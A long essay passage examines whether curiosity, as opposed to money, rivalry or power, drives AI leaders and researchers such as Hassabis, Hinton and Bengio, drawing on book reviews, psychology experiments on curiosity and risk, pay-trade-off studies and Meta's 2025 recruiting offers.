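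Hassabis describes his motive in almost religious terms. He told Mallaby that he was "first and foremost a scientist", that his goal was to understand nature, and that doing science was like reading the mind of God. The Wire's review repeats his description of sitting at his desk at two in the morning and feeling that reality was screaming at him, trying to tell him something. Mallaby believes him, and writes in a passage quoted in CFR's announcement of the book that Hassabis's goal is "scientific enlightenment, not money or power".

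Hassabis's handling of AlphaFold is some evidence that curiosity motivates him. After two years, DeepMind had the world's best system for predicting protein shapes, and the team's leader wanted to declare victory and move on. Hassabis insisted on continuing until the predictions were accurate enough to be useful for designing medicines. He had listened to the scientists' meetings, and they still had plenty of ideas to try. When the leader said it was impossible, Hassabis replaced him, and by 2020 the new team had solved the problem. Someone who only wanted to beat the competition would have had little reason to continue. But Hassabis's stated reason was partly practical, and a complete solution also promised far more fame than a lead over a few academic groups.

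Mallaby had expected to need tact when he raised the parallel with nuclear weapons, but he told the launch audience that the leaders of AI companies bring it up themselves. Hassabis told him that DeepMind's first office was beside the crossing where the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. As Mallaby retold it, Hassabis found this perfect, "because we are the new Manhattan Project". That sounds more like pride than dread. But the comparison was also part of his idea of safety, since a single project with all the best people would have had no one to race. According to the LessWrong review, he imagined bringing elite scientists together in a secluded research centre to build a safe superintelligence.

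### Einstein or Ender

The LessWrong reviewer doubts that Hassabis can be the pure scientist he describes, because Hassabis also identifies strongly with Ender Wiggin. Ender is the boy in Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Game* who commands humanity's fleet in the decisive battle against an alien species. Someone who wants to be Ender has to be in command at the decisive moment. The reviewer thinks Hassabis has divided his effort between the two ambitions and is wrong to try to be "both Einstein and Ender".

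Hassabis's reaction to ChatGPT looks much more like Ender's. After OpenAI released the chatbot in November 2022, he told Mallaby that this was war and that OpenAI had parked its tanks on DeepMind's lawn. Someone who only wanted to know what language models could do would have found the release fascinating. Mallaby writes that Hassabis was "furiously competitive" and saw no choice but to rush forward, however much he wished to slow the approach of AGI. Digitopoly's *Book review* describes every leader in the book as fiercely competitive. It says that the wish to win for its own sake often takes over, and that Hassabis's desire to understand intelligence belongs to his "reflective moments".

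Hassabis's taste in science may have slowed DeepMind down. The LessWrong review quotes Mallaby's account of how Hassabis and his colleagues looked down on OpenAI's work as engineering, "all brute force and no intelligence". In about 2019, DeepMind underestimated how much language models would improve just from being larger and training on more text, and it fell behind for a while. Ilya Sutskever, who left Google to become OpenAI's chief scientist, loved that OpenAI revered its engineers.

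If that account is right, the attraction of elegant ideas drew some of the world's best AI researchers away from the method that advanced the field fastest, and competition then brought them back to it. This weakens the claim that the technically sweet drives the race, although sweetness is partly a matter of taste, and some of OpenAI's researchers may have found it beautiful that such a simple recipe kept working. DeepMind's preference for science also produced AlphaFold, which was very important but did not put DeepMind ahead in the race to build chatbots.

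Reviewers also question what Hassabis says about power. He told Mallaby that power in itself did not interest him. The Wire's reviewers contrast this with how he eased out his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman under cover of a misconduct investigation, when they think a simple conversation could have been enough. The Critic, which calls Hassabis "ferociously clever and competitive", says that Britain likes its scientists humble and that he obligingly fits that image.

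Mallaby's judgement is not entirely independent either. He held many of the interviews in a pub near Hassabis's home, and The Chip Letter suggests that he may have grown a little too close to his subject. The Wire says that his admiration sometimes becomes advocacy. He did not interview Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, but the book includes Hassabis's opinion that Altman "seems like he's doing it for power". Readers therefore get Hassabis's own account of his motives, but a rival's account of Altman's. People feel their own curiosity but see only what their competitors do, so they can easily conclude that they are more interested in science and less interested in power than their competitors are.

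### Altman, Brin and Bengio

Altman has also invoked Oppenheimer, telling the *New York Times* in 2023 that "technology happens because it is possible", which the newspaper described as a paraphrase of Oppenheimer. Mallaby told the CFR audience that Altman volunteers the fact that he and Oppenheimer share a birthday. Altman's paraphrase omits the "technically sweet" appeal of the work, and with it any mention of people enjoying the work or deciding to do it. Someone who loved the research, the money or the power would find this account equally convenient, so it is almost no evidence of which one motivates Altman.

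Money probably does not explain why Google co-founder Sergey Brin returned to work on AI, since he was already one of the richest people in the world. He gave up his management role at Google's parent company in 2019 and came back after ChatGPT appeared. At Google's developer conference in May 2025, he said that no computer scientist should be retired at such a time.

Even a billionaire like Sergey Brin can want to win. In February 2025 he wrote to Google's AI staff that the "final race to A.G.I. is afoot" and recommended working about sixty hours a week. The timing of his return to Google does not show whether curiosity or competition drove him, because ChatGPT made AI more exciting and threatened Google's main business at the same time. Returning to the laboratory in 2020, when the research was already interesting and few people thought Google was losing, would have been much clearer evidence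 of curiosity.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton for work on neural networks, came across the arguments about catastrophic risk years before he acted on them. Since 2023 he has said that he looked the other way because he wanted to feel good about his research. Oppenheimer described scientists who postpone the argument, but in Bengio's account a scientist who enjoys the work and is proud of it finds reasons to think the danger is small or far away.

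If Bengio is right about himself, a researcher can sincerely say that he weighed the risks and found them acceptable, and still be wrong. Hinton's statement that he was not very aware of the risks could be a similar sincere error. So could his 2015 forecast of 2070 for AGI, although many researchers with less to lose also thought it was far off.

Bengio's account is credible because giving it could harm his reputation. One of the field's most respected scientists was in effect admitting that his feelings had distorted his judgement on a question of enormous importance. He has also acted on it by signing the March 2023 open letter that called for a pause in developing more powerful systems, moving his own research to safety, and launching a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to pursue that work. However, he was explaining his earlier state of mind after he had changed his views, and people who change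 their minds tend to look for a flaw in how they used to think.

### The case for disbelief

In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao compares the leading AI companies to colonial empires. She argues that OpenAI's mission to benefit humanity may have begun as sincere idealism but has become a very effective way to gather resources and power. She criticizes claims about benefiting humanity more than claims about curiosity, but her argument is a good one and applies easily to both.

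A leader who says he could not resist the science implies that he is gifted, not greedy, and not entirely responsible for what happens next. Researchers want to work for such a person, and politicians are less inclined to regulate him. The Chip Letter notes that Mallaby's portrait is plainly meant to reassure readers that they would rather see Hassabis reach AGI first than Altman or Elon Musk. That impression is valuable to Google, whether or not it is accurate.

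Critics can also point out that leaders with different stated motives have behaved alike. Altman talks about what is possible, Hassabis talks about the mind of God, and OpenAI's founders wrote about benefiting humanity. All of them raised or accepted enormous sums and sped up when a competitor pulled ahead. If people act the same way whatever reasons they give, those reasons probably explain little, and their shared incentives probably explain more. The LessWrong reviewer reasons similarly about the claim that American companies must race because of China, and suspects that it rationalises a competition their leaders wanted anyway.

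Safety can serve the same purpose. The Wire's review lists the attempts at outside control that Mallaby describes as failures, including an independent review panel for DeepMind's health work, OpenAI's non-profit board and Hassabis's hope for an international body modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Hassabis now says he will try to be in the room where people make the decisions. He may well be the best person to have there, but this safety plan requires him to keep his job and stay at the front of the race, as someone who simply wanted power would also do.

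A frank warning about danger no longer proves much about the speaker's motives either. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, writes that Anthropic's new shareholders cannot complain that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, failed to warn them, since he had talked about bioweapons and even human extinction and they bought the shares anyway. Hinton told Kennedy he was pleased that the company was warning people, and he may be right to be. A warning can be both useful to the public and good for business, but if the speaker loses nothing by giving it, a cynic could give it as easily as an honest person.

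These are good reasons to discount what executives say about themselves, though they don't show that the executives are lying. If people would claim to be curious whether or not they were, their claims are uninformative, and evidence of their motives has to come from elsewhere. Hassabis turned down money to pursue science as a teenager, when he had no company to promote and no regulator to soothe. Digitopoly's review also reports that he took a doctorate in neuroscience after his first company failed, and only then decided that academic laboratories moved too slowly for him. These choices suggest that his interest in science is sincere, since someone who was only pretending would have found a quicker way to get rich.

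### What Hinton gained by admitting it

Hinton's answer to Bostrom is much harder to explain as public relations. He acknowledged that he could have given the usual arguments, presumably about medicine, productivity and the certainty that others would do it anyway, which would have made him look responsible. Instead he told Bostrom, a philosopher famous for worrying about AI, that he expected governments to terrorise people with his field's inventions, and that he carried on because discovery was too sweet. Khatchadourian noticed that he smiled awkwardly. The remark reflected badly on Hinton and did nothing to promote Google, and he later regretted it.

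Hinton's answer, like Oppenheimer's description of scientists' habits, is more credible because it was unflattering, but only up to a point. Curiosity is a less flattering motive than curing disease but a more flattering one than money. His answer is therefore strong evidence that altruism was not his main reason in 2015, but weaker evidence that money was not one of his reasons. He worked for Google when he spoke, and ten years later he said he had gone there for the money.

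In the interview with Rogelberg, Hinton contrasted curious researchers with profit-seeking owners, which flatters researchers, including him. According to Lichtenberg, he said in 2026 that someone with stock options who wanted to reach a trillion dollars quickly would just build a huge computer and get on with it, whereas someone interested in humanity's future might try many different approaches in the hope of developing AI that cares about people. Many researchers at frontier laboratories also have stock options, so it is harder to separate curious employees from greedy owners than it was when Hinton was a graduate student.

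These accounts may also not be independent evidence of the same feeling, because Hinton, Altman and Hassabis all know the story of Oppenheimer, as do the journalists who interview them. A famous phrase gives people a ready-made explanation for their behaviour, and they may adopt it without looking very hard at what they felt. The older evidence does not have this weakness. Hinton was disappointed by his physiology course, and Hassabis left his cheque uncashed, long before either had any reason to compare himself with Oppenheimer.

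## Experiments and surveys on curiosity as a motive

In a controlled experiment, a psychologist can make people curious and watch what they do, instead of relying on their later testimony about why they did it. *The Pandora Effect* (Hsee and Ruan, 2016) describes four experiments in which curious people exposed themselves to unpleasant things, including electric shocks, for no obvious benefit. Hsee and Ruan thought the findings were particularly relevant to scientists, whom they saw as a highly curious community, but they did not test any scientists.

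### Pens that might give a shock

In the first experiment, 54 students came to a laboratory and waited for what they believed was the real study. The researchers showed them ten pens, supposedly left over from earlier work, and said the students could click them to pass the time. Half the students saw five pens with red stickers, which would give a shock, and five with green stickers, which would not. The other half saw ten pens with yellow stickers and knew only that some had batteries. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Curiosity Leads Us to Seek Out Unpleasant, Even Painful, Outcomes*, on average the students who knew which pens would give a shock clicked about one green pen and two red ones, while those who didn't know clicked about five pens. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Curiosity Gets the Better of Us* (2016) reports that the shocks were roughly 60 volts.

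Uncertainty made the students click more, but it caused few extra shocks. Half of the pens were live, according to Scientific American's *Curiosity Is Not Intrinsically Good*, so five clicks would have brought two or three shocks on average, while the students with labelled pens took about two. Oddly, the students with labelled pens clicked more red ones than green ones, even though they knew the red ones were live. Some may have wanted to find out what the shock felt like, and others may just have been bored.

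Boredom and curiosity are hard to tell apart in studies of this kind. In the experiments reported in *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, people asked to entertain themselves with their own thoughts could give themselves four types of shock, including one of random strength. A large majority tried all four, but they showed no clear preference for the random shock, which someone drawn to uncertainty should have liked best. Fewer people shocked themselves when they could try each strength beforehand. This fits curiosity, since they had less left to find out, and many participants said in interviews that they had been curious. But a few people in each experiment gave themselves hundreds of shocks, and they probably weren't still learning much by the end.

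Hsee and Ruan's second experiment avoids part of this problem. Each student saw ten pens of each colour, so a bored student could have passed the time equally well with any colour. The students again clicked more uncertain pens than pens of either other kind.

In the third experiment, students saw 48 buttons on a screen that played sounds when clicked. Some were labelled as fingernails on a chalkboard, some as running water, and some with a question mark, which meant either sound was equally likely. Students who had mostly question marks clicked about 39 buttons, while those who had mostly labelled ones clicked about 28. Those who clicked more said they felt worse afterwards. Curiosity can move people to seek an answer even when getting it gives them little pleasure. Oppenheimer and Hinton both spoke of sweetness, but a researcher could be just as drawn to a result and feel miserable on reaching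 it.

In the last experiment, people online could click on obscured pictures to reveal unpleasant insects, such as centipedes and cockroaches. When the researchers first asked them to predict how they would feel about their choice, they clicked on fewer pictures and felt happier overall. A few moments of thought beforehand therefore made a difference, which matters for the scientists Oppenheimer described, who build first and argue afterwards. Thinking ahead may not work as well for bigger temptations. Oppenheimer, for example, had thought hard about what a hydrogen bomb would do and still came round to the idea of building one.

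### Gambling for the secret of a magic trick

The students with the pens could not know how likely a shock was. In *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger*, Lau, Ozono and colleagues (2020) showed people the odds. Participants watched short videos of magic tricks and rated from 1 to 7 how much they wanted to know the solution. They then saw a wheel of fortune, which showed a chance of losing between one in six and five in six, and decided whether to gamble. Winning improved their chances of seeing how the trick worked, and losing made a longer shock at the end of the session more likely. The participants also gambled for food, after at least two hours without eating, which let the researchers compare curiosity with hunger.

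In the first experiment, 32 people gambled less often as the risk of a shock rose, so they evidently wanted to avoid it. At the same risk, though, they gambled more often when they were more curious. Hunger had almost the same effect. An equal rise in rating multiplied the odds of accepting a gamble by about 3.2 for curiosity about magic tricks and 3.1 for hunger for food.

No one received a shock during or after the gambling. The researchers had demonstrated the shock beforehand, setting its strength for each person at a level that was uncomfortable but not painful, and participants wore electrodes throughout. In the later experiments, 89% of participants rated their expectation of a shock at 3 or more out of 5. Some of those who chose 3 may have been only half convinced, and a person who doubts that the shock will come has less to fear from gambling.

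Lau and colleagues tested whether curiosity leads people to take more risks by making them underestimate the danger. They asked another 29 people to estimate their chance of winning before deciding whether to gamble. The estimates followed the odds shown on the wheel, and curiosity made no detectable difference. For the magic tricks, the data favoured a model of the estimates without curiosity over one with it by more than 170 to one. When participants were curious, they took the risk even though they judged it about as accurately as when they weren't.

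This is closer to Hinton's answer to Bostrom than to Bengio's account of looking away from the danger. But the experiment does not count against Bengio, because a wheel with coloured slices shows the odds plainly and leaves very little room for wishful thinking. Nobody can show the risk from AI that clearly. Experts' estimates of the chance of a catastrophe range from almost zero to more than half, so a researcher who would like the risk to be small can easily find a respectable low estimate.

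Another 61 people gambled in a brain scanner, about half of them for the secrets of magic tricks and the others for the answers to trivia questions. The scans showed more activity in the striatum, a brain region that helps to process rewards, when people accepted a gamble than when they refused one. The pattern was much the same for food and for answers. Lau and colleagues think that both can trigger incentive salience, an urge to get something that is separate from how much a person expects to enjoy it. This would help to explain why Hsee and Ruan's students kept clicking buttons that made them feel worse. But the striatum has other functions, and the researchers warn that its activity could reflect some other part of making a decision.

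In the scanner, food influenced people's choices more than curiosity did, perhaps because the long preparations had made them hungrier. Curiosity about a card trick was about as strong as mild hunger, and sometimes weaker, which is still impressive for information with no use. Participants earned the same hourly payment or course credit whether or not they gambled, and nobody was competing with them for the answer. On a very small scale, then, curiosity can make people take a risk without money, status or rivalry, which is the strictest sense in which it could be an independent motive.

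### Risks to oneself and risks to other people

Chicago Booth Review quotes Hsee asking whether people look for ways to alter the human genome or make new weapons of mass destruction partly to satisfy their curiosity, without enough attention to the risks. The experiments can't settle that question, because a student who clicked a pen hurt only himself, briefly, and could stop at any time, while most people harmed by an AI catastrophe would never have agreed to the risk.

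People may well be more careful when someone else will get the shock. In *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making*, Molly Crockett and colleagues (2014) found that most people would give up more money to spare a stranger painful shocks than to spare themselves. If people weigh curiosity against shocks in the same way, fewer students would click a pen that might shock someone in the next room than one that might shock themselves.

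However, Crockett's participants knew how many shocks a particular stranger would receive. A researcher at a frontier laboratory makes a small contribution to a system that thousands of people are building, and that may or may not hurt anyone, probably in a way nobody has quite foreseen. This makes the harm much easier to ignore. The pen and magic-trick experiments don't come close to testing this situation, but psychologists could study it by giving each of a hundred people a button that adds one percentage point to a stranger's chance of a shock and reveals a secret they want to know.

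The experiments also measure a temptation that lasts for seconds. Clicking a pen takes no effort, whereas training a frontier model takes months, a large staff and approval from managers who have to find the money. Over those months, people have plenty of time to think about consequences, which helped in the insect experiment, but also to grow attached to the project and the salary. The experiments make it more believable that curiosity can outweigh a known risk, but they can't show, even roughly, how much risk to other people a scientist would accept for an interesting result.

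### Whether pay crowds out curiosity

Frontier laboratories pay their researchers, and if pay reduces curiosity, the motive that Oppenheimer described might be fading as the field gets richer. Psychologists have studied this effect, known as crowding out, since the early 1970s. In a typical experiment, people work on an enjoyable puzzle, and some of them receive money for it. The experimenter then stops paying, leaves each person alone with the puzzle and secretly times how long they keep playing. If those who had been paid stop sooner than the others, the reward has reduced their intrinsic motivation.

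By 2014, researchers had published nine meta-analyses in the debate over how often rewards reduce people's intrinsic motivation. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance*, Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford (2014) thought this debate had drawn attention away from the more practical question of whether people who enjoy a task do it better, and whether they still do when they are also rewarded. They combined 183 samples from schools, workplaces and physical activities such as sport, covering more than 212,000 people.

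People who enjoyed a task more tended to perform better. The correlation was 0.26, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was 0.27 in studies that offered no reward and 0.36 in studies that offered one, so rewards did not make enjoyment irrelevant. The correlation was weaker when the reward depended directly on performance, as a sales commission does (0.30), than when the link was looser, as it is for a base salary (0.45).

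Cerasoli and colleagues call this difference crowding out, but they use the term in an unusual sense. They mean that enjoyment predicts performance less well when there is a direct reward, which could happen even if people enjoyed the work as much as ever. A salesman on commission may work hard even when he is bored, so his boredom no longer shows in his sales.

They also looked at crowding out in the usual sense, a fall in enjoyment. Participants enjoyed the task about as much in studies that offered a reward as in studies that didn't (a correlation of 0.06). But they enjoyed it much less in studies with direct rewards than in studies with indirect ones. That correlation was very large, at 0.78, but it comes from only 13 samples and compares different groups of people doing different things. Employers may be more likely to pay by results when the work is already dull.

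Most of the other evidence in the meta-analysis has a similar weakness. Only five of the studies deliberately changed how much people enjoyed a task. The others measured enjoyment and performance together, and people often come to enjoy what they are good at. The figure of 0.45 for indirect rewards rests on eight samples whose results varied widely. About two-thirds of all the samples came from schools and universities, where the reward might be a grade or course credit. The link between enjoyment and performance was also stronger for subjective measures of performance (0.39) than for objective ones (0.26), so part of the link may arise because people who like their work think better of it.

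For AI research, the most useful result is probably that financial incentives and intrinsic motivation contribute differently to the quantity and quality of work. Cerasoli and colleagues combined their data with an earlier meta-analysis of financial incentives to estimate the contribution of each motive when both were considered together. Incentives had a weight of 0.33 for quantity and 0.06 for quality, while intrinsic motivation had weights of 0.24 and 0.35. Bonuses might therefore lead a laboratory's staff to run more experiments, but whether those experiments were worth running would depend more on the staff's interest in the work. The two motives together explained only 12% to 18% of the differences in performance, so much of the rest may come from talent, training, luck and, in AI, the number of chips available.

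Other research suggests that money has a weaker effect on performance than economists usually assume. A meta-analysis of economics experiments by Zuzana Irsova and co-authors corrected for the tendency of journals to publish striking results and found that incentives improved performance only weakly in the laboratory. The kind of reward matters too. *Rethinking worker motivation* (Asri and Asri, 2026) describes a large online experiment in which bonuses for the top performers lowered motivation and productivity, because workers discouraged by the competition performed poorly or quit early. Researchers who have competed for a place at a frontier AI laboratory are probably harder to discourage, so this result may not apply to them.

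Much of a frontier researcher's pay is salary and company shares. One person's work in a given month has little effect on either, so they resemble the indirect rewards that were associated with high enjoyment in the meta-analysis. A large bonus for finishing a model by a certain date would be a direct reward, and more likely to crowd out curiosity. None of these studies included people who earn as much as frontier researchers do. Still, there is no good reason to assume that someone with a very high salary has stopped caring about the puzzle.

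### What moves industrial scientists

Cerasoli and colleagues cite a 1997 survey that asked 550 people in several industries what motivated them at work. Good wages came first, and interesting work came fifth. Scientists with doctorates might well answer differently, since they have usually spent years on low pay to study something that interested them.

In *What Makes Them Tick?* (2010), Henry Sauermann and Wesley Cohen compared the motives of more than 1,700 scientists and engineers with doctorates who worked in industry with how many patents they had applied for. The respondents had rated the importance of job features such as salary, security, independence and intellectual challenge. Those who cared more about intellectual challenge, independence or money tended to have more patent applications, while those who cared more about job security or responsibility tended to have fewer.

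Scientists who worked longer hours had more patents, but hours explained little of the connection between scientists' motives, including curiosity, and their patents. Sauermann and Cohen concluded that motives mainly affect the character of a scientist's effort, such as which problems a person picks and how he approaches them. This agrees with the meta-analysis, where enjoyment mattered more for quality than for quantity.

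The study is the best survey evidence for the modest claim that curiosity speeds up progress when other motives are unchanged. It is less useful for contrasting curiosity with greed, since the desire for money was also associated with more patents. It also does not show whether the motives or the patents came first. Scientists who have had several good ideas may come to value challenge because they have learnt that they can meet it, and those whose projects keep failing may start to worry about job security. A person can also want intellectual challenge at work without being drawn, as Oppenheimer was, to one particular design.

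### AI researchers on why they do the work

Very few surveys cover the motives of people in AI. In one from 2022, Cook asked game-AI researchers why they had written a recent paper, and nobody mentioned commercialisation. Cook put this open question first so that the list of factors in the next question would not suggest answers. The researchers then rated how important each factor was to their work. Personal interest had the highest average rating, at 4.7 out of 5, and commercialisation had the lowest, at 1.93 overall and 1.5 among those under 30.

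These scores probably make researchers look less interested in money than they are. Commercialisation means selling the research or starting a company, and a researcher with no wish to do either may still want a good salary. Cook adds that games companies dislike risk and that young researchers have few business contacts, so many of them may have had little chance to make money from their work. The ratings also let someone give full marks to both interest and promotion without having to say which he would give up.

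The low response rate of 23% may also have raised the score for interest, because people who are fond of their subject are more likely to fill in a colleague's questionnaire about why they chose it. Scientists also know that curiosity is a respectable answer, and Cook thinks the reluctance to talk about money that Lam found may have affected this survey too.

Game-AI researchers leave their personal interest out of their papers. Cook describes doing this too. As a doctoral student, Cook built ANGELINA, a program that designs video games, out of curiosity about whether such a program was possible. The first paper about it said that programs like it could ease the burden on game developers, but offered no evidence that they would. Cook also wrote some papers mainly to help with job applications. Researchers seem to give each audience the motive it expects, so papers understate curiosity and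 surveys may overstate it.

They may also misjudge their own interests. In 2012, no paper at one of the main games conferences used machine learning to generate game content automatically. In 2021, 12 of the 18 papers on automatic content generation used it. Cook attributes some of this growth to exciting results and some to funding and other outside pressures. A researcher who switched to machine learning in those years could sincerely call it fascinating without ever knowing whether he would have been as interested if the grants had gone elsewhere.

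Academics who study games are a poor substitute for the people who train frontier models, because they have less money, smaller computers and no rival company about to release a product. No published survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked the staff of frontier laboratories why they do the work. Sun's interviews are perhaps the closest thing, but they were off the record, and nobody can count the answers. A company could quickly survey its own staff, but they might hesitate to tell their employer that they are motivated by their shares in the company.

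### Opposition to a halt

Larger surveys of AI researchers tend to ask what they think should happen, and readers sometimes infer motives from the answers. For its 2025 report on the future of AI research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people, most of them academics. About 70% opposed halting research aimed at AGI until there was a way to fully control such systems. This looks like what Oppenheimer described, since most respondents wanted to go ahead before anyone knew how to control the result.

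But people who take no pleasure in the research could oppose a halt for many reasons. They may expect AGI to cure diseases, or fear that a halt would bind only the countries that respected it. They may believe that researchers can't learn to control a system without building early versions of it, or that nobody will ever control one "fully", so the halt would never end. Some would lose their jobs. Others may have thought the question premature, since about three-quarters of the respondents considered it unlikely that scaling up the methods of the time would lead to AGI. The respondents weren't indifferent to risk either, since 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly.

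Support for a halt is just as hard to interpret, because a person can find a problem irresistible and still want to be stopped from working on it, much as a smoker may vote for a ban on cigarettes. Hinton and Bengio both loved the research, and both now warn against the way companies are pursuing it.

A survey could better isolate curiosity as a motive by asking whether respondents would accept a halt that every company and country verifiably joined, with their salaries guaranteed and safety research exempt. Those who still refused could hardly be worried about rivals or their income, though some would be thinking of the diseases AI might help cure.

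## What researchers give up in pay and why they change jobs

People can say in a survey that interest matters more to them than money without giving up any money, but someone who takes the worse paid of two jobs gives up income. Economists call the preferences people show through their choices "revealed preferences." A scientist who turns down $100,000 a year for a job paying $80,000 must value something about the second job at $20,000 a year or more. It could be the research, but it could also be the colleagues, the city or the prospect of a better job later.

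### Several offers to the same scientist

Simply comparing salaries in jobs with more and less freedom can mislead us about how much pay scientists will give up for freedom, because the ablest scientists can often get both high pay and freedom. A brilliant biologist may have a higher salary and more freedom than a mediocre one, so the comparison could suggest that freedom raises pay.

*Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), by the economist Scott Stern, compares different job offers made to the same person, so differences in ability can't explain why one employer offers less than another. Stern surveyed biologists with doctorates who were finishing their first research post at a leading medical centre or university and looking for a long-term job. Many had several binding offers at once.

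Williams (2015) explains in *Scientific workforce*, a set of MIT lecture notes, that when Stern compared job offers made to the same person, the jobs that allowed publishing paid about 20% less. The result was similar when he left out universities. Jobs with very good colleagues and a free choice of projects also tended to pay less. When he ignored who had received which offer, the jobs that allowed publishing seemed to pay slightly more, though the difference could have been chance.

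The sample was small, with 164 offers to 66 people. Stern also had to assume that employers were equally serious about all their offers, and that jobs with more science didn't differ in some other way he hadn't asked about. He checked the first assumption by comparing the offers people accepted with those they rejected, and found them similar.

The 20% may understate how much the biologists valued science. In Stern's model, a company that lets its scientists publish may also get better work from them, and they can bargain for a share of the gain. Suppose a biologist values publishing at $30,000 a year, and allowing it makes him worth an extra $30,000 to the company. If he secures a third of that gain, his salary falls by only $20,000.

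It is less clear that the biologists accepted lower pay out of curiosity. Publications show later employers how good a scientist is, so a young biologist might accept a lower salary now to earn a higher one in ten years. Williams notes that Stern's study does not rule this out. Publishing also has more to do with recognition than with the pleasure of solving problems, since a scientist can enjoy solving a problem without publishing the solution. The lower pay in jobs that let scientists choose their own projects is better evidence of curiosity, though people value autonomy for other reasons too.

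### Scientists who would give up publishing for free

An average pay discount of 20% can include people who would give up far more and people who would give up nothing. In *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, Sauermann and Roach (2014) studied more than 1,900 science and engineering doctoral candidates who were about to look for work. Some would not give up publishing for almost any amount of money, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up for no extra pay.

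For *The Price of Silence*, an earlier version of the research, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept at companies that differed only in their rules on publishing. Some seemed to regard publishing as a burden. The researchers report that scientists who valued publishing for their job prospects asked for less extra pay to give it up than those who wanted to advance knowledge. This makes it a little harder to dismiss Stern's discount as career planning.

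These answers were about hypothetical jobs, however. A student who says that no salary would be enough has probably never had to turn down a very large one, and might choose differently if the offer were real.

Sauermann and Roach also found that candidates who thought themselves very able, or who trained at top institutions, wanted more money to give up publishing. In the earlier version of their paper, they concluded that companies would struggle to recruit the best scientists without letting them publish. Frontier laboratories have since hired many of the best AI researchers while keeping their most valuable methods secret. These laboratories pay much more than the companies in the studies did, and they have tens of thousands of chips, a resource biologists rarely needed from an employer.

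Companies may also attract the people who mind secrecy least. Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science*, found that doctoral students who preferred industry cared less about academic norms such as publishing, and more about salary and access to resources, than those who wanted to be academics. These preferences don't necessarily make them less curious, since some research questions require expensive equipment.

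### Meta's offers in 2025

In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, offered AI researchers very large sums to help the company catch up after its Llama 4 model disappointed. Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in *Thanks for Your $1 Billion Job Offer, Mark Zuckerberg. I'm Gonna Pass* that he tried to buy Thinking Machines Lab, a startup led by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati. When she refused, he approached more than a dozen of her roughly 50 employees. He offered one co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, a package that could have been worth $1.5 billion over at least six years if Tulloch received top bonuses and Meta's share price rose extraordinarily. Meta called this description of the offer "inaccurate and ridiculous". Tulloch declined, and none of his colleagues left either.

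Tulloch's choice, which had seemed to put something else ahead of money, didn't last. In October 2025, according to Shah, writing for Reuters, Thinking Machines confirmed that he had left "for personal reasons", and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that he had gone to Meta. Ynet's *Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI shaken by billion-dollar pay, exits and fears* reports that he decided to leave Meta as well, less than a year after he arrived.

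Tulloch had faced a similar choice in 2016, when he was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook and OpenAI was offering new recruits $300,000, including a bonus. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in an email that Tulloch was very close to saying yes but was worried about the large pay cut. Tulloch joined only in 2023, when ChatGPT was famous and OpenAI's value had soared. Neither his decision in 2016 nor his refusal in the summer of 2025 is enough on its own to judge how much money mattered to him, because the first suggests that it mattered a lot and the second that it hardly did.

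Other researchers accepted Meta's offers. Matt Deitke took a $250 million package after Zuckerberg intervened personally, according to Oneindia. By August 2025 Meta had contacted more than 100 people at OpenAI and hired at least ten. It had also hired at least two people from Anthropic, both former Meta employees. These figures can't be used to calculate a refusal rate, because being contacted by a recruiter doesn't mean receiving an offer, and nobody outside the companies knows how many people discussed salary.

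People familiar with the matter also told Jin and Hagey that some OpenAI researchers had stayed because they thought OpenAI was the closest to AGI, preferred a smaller company, and did not want their work to end up in a product that depended on advertising. Wanting to be where AGI is closest could come from curiosity, from a desire to be famous for building it, or from a hope that it would cure diseases. The objection to advertising is a matter of principle or taste and has little to do with the pleasure of research.

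The refusals also cost these researchers less than the headlines suggested, because many of them owned shares in the companies they stayed with. Investors had valued Thinking Machines at $12 billion, according to Startup Daily's *YEAH BUT NAH*. A co-founder with a hypothetical 5% stake would have had $600 million on paper, and perhaps much more if the company did well. Fortune reported in August 2025 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his employees were refusing Meta's $100 million offers even though he did not match them. Anthropic was then worth about $170 billion, and its employees had good reason to expect that to rise. Some may have stayed out of devotion to its work on safety, but staying could also have made sense as an investment.

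When several people left Thinking Machines in January 2026, a former OpenAI researcher in touch with its staff told Fortune (2026) that the departures "have more to do with money than otherwise". Shares in a young startup are risky, while Google and Meta had offered stock that researchers could sometimes sell within months, and OpenAI and Anthropic were talking about going public. If that account is right, the same people who had chosen Thinking Machines shares over Meta's offers were now leaving partly to get shares elsewhere.

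### Leaving to choose the research

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta after 12 years to found a company that would "continue the Advanced Machine Intelligence research program" he had been pursuing there (Channels TV, 2025). He thinks large language models, which learn to predict text, will never really understand the world. He wants to build systems that learn by observing their physical surroundings and acting in them.

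In an interview with the *Financial Times*, which Landymore summarises, Yann LeCun recalled having "carte blanche" when he started at Meta and knowing that money would not be a problem. Zuckerberg later put Alexandr Wang, almost four decades younger than LeCun, in charge of the company's new AI operation and of LeCun himself. "You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do," LeCun said, The Decoder reports.

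LeCun's departure is good evidence that he valued the freedom to follow his own ideas, since he had defended them for years and kept working on them after he left. But he was also an eminent researcher with a new, much younger boss, and pride could have moved him as much as curiosity. Either way, he doesn't fit Oppenheimer's description, because he has long dismissed warnings that AI could wipe out humanity and so wasn't pressing on with work he thought catastrophic.

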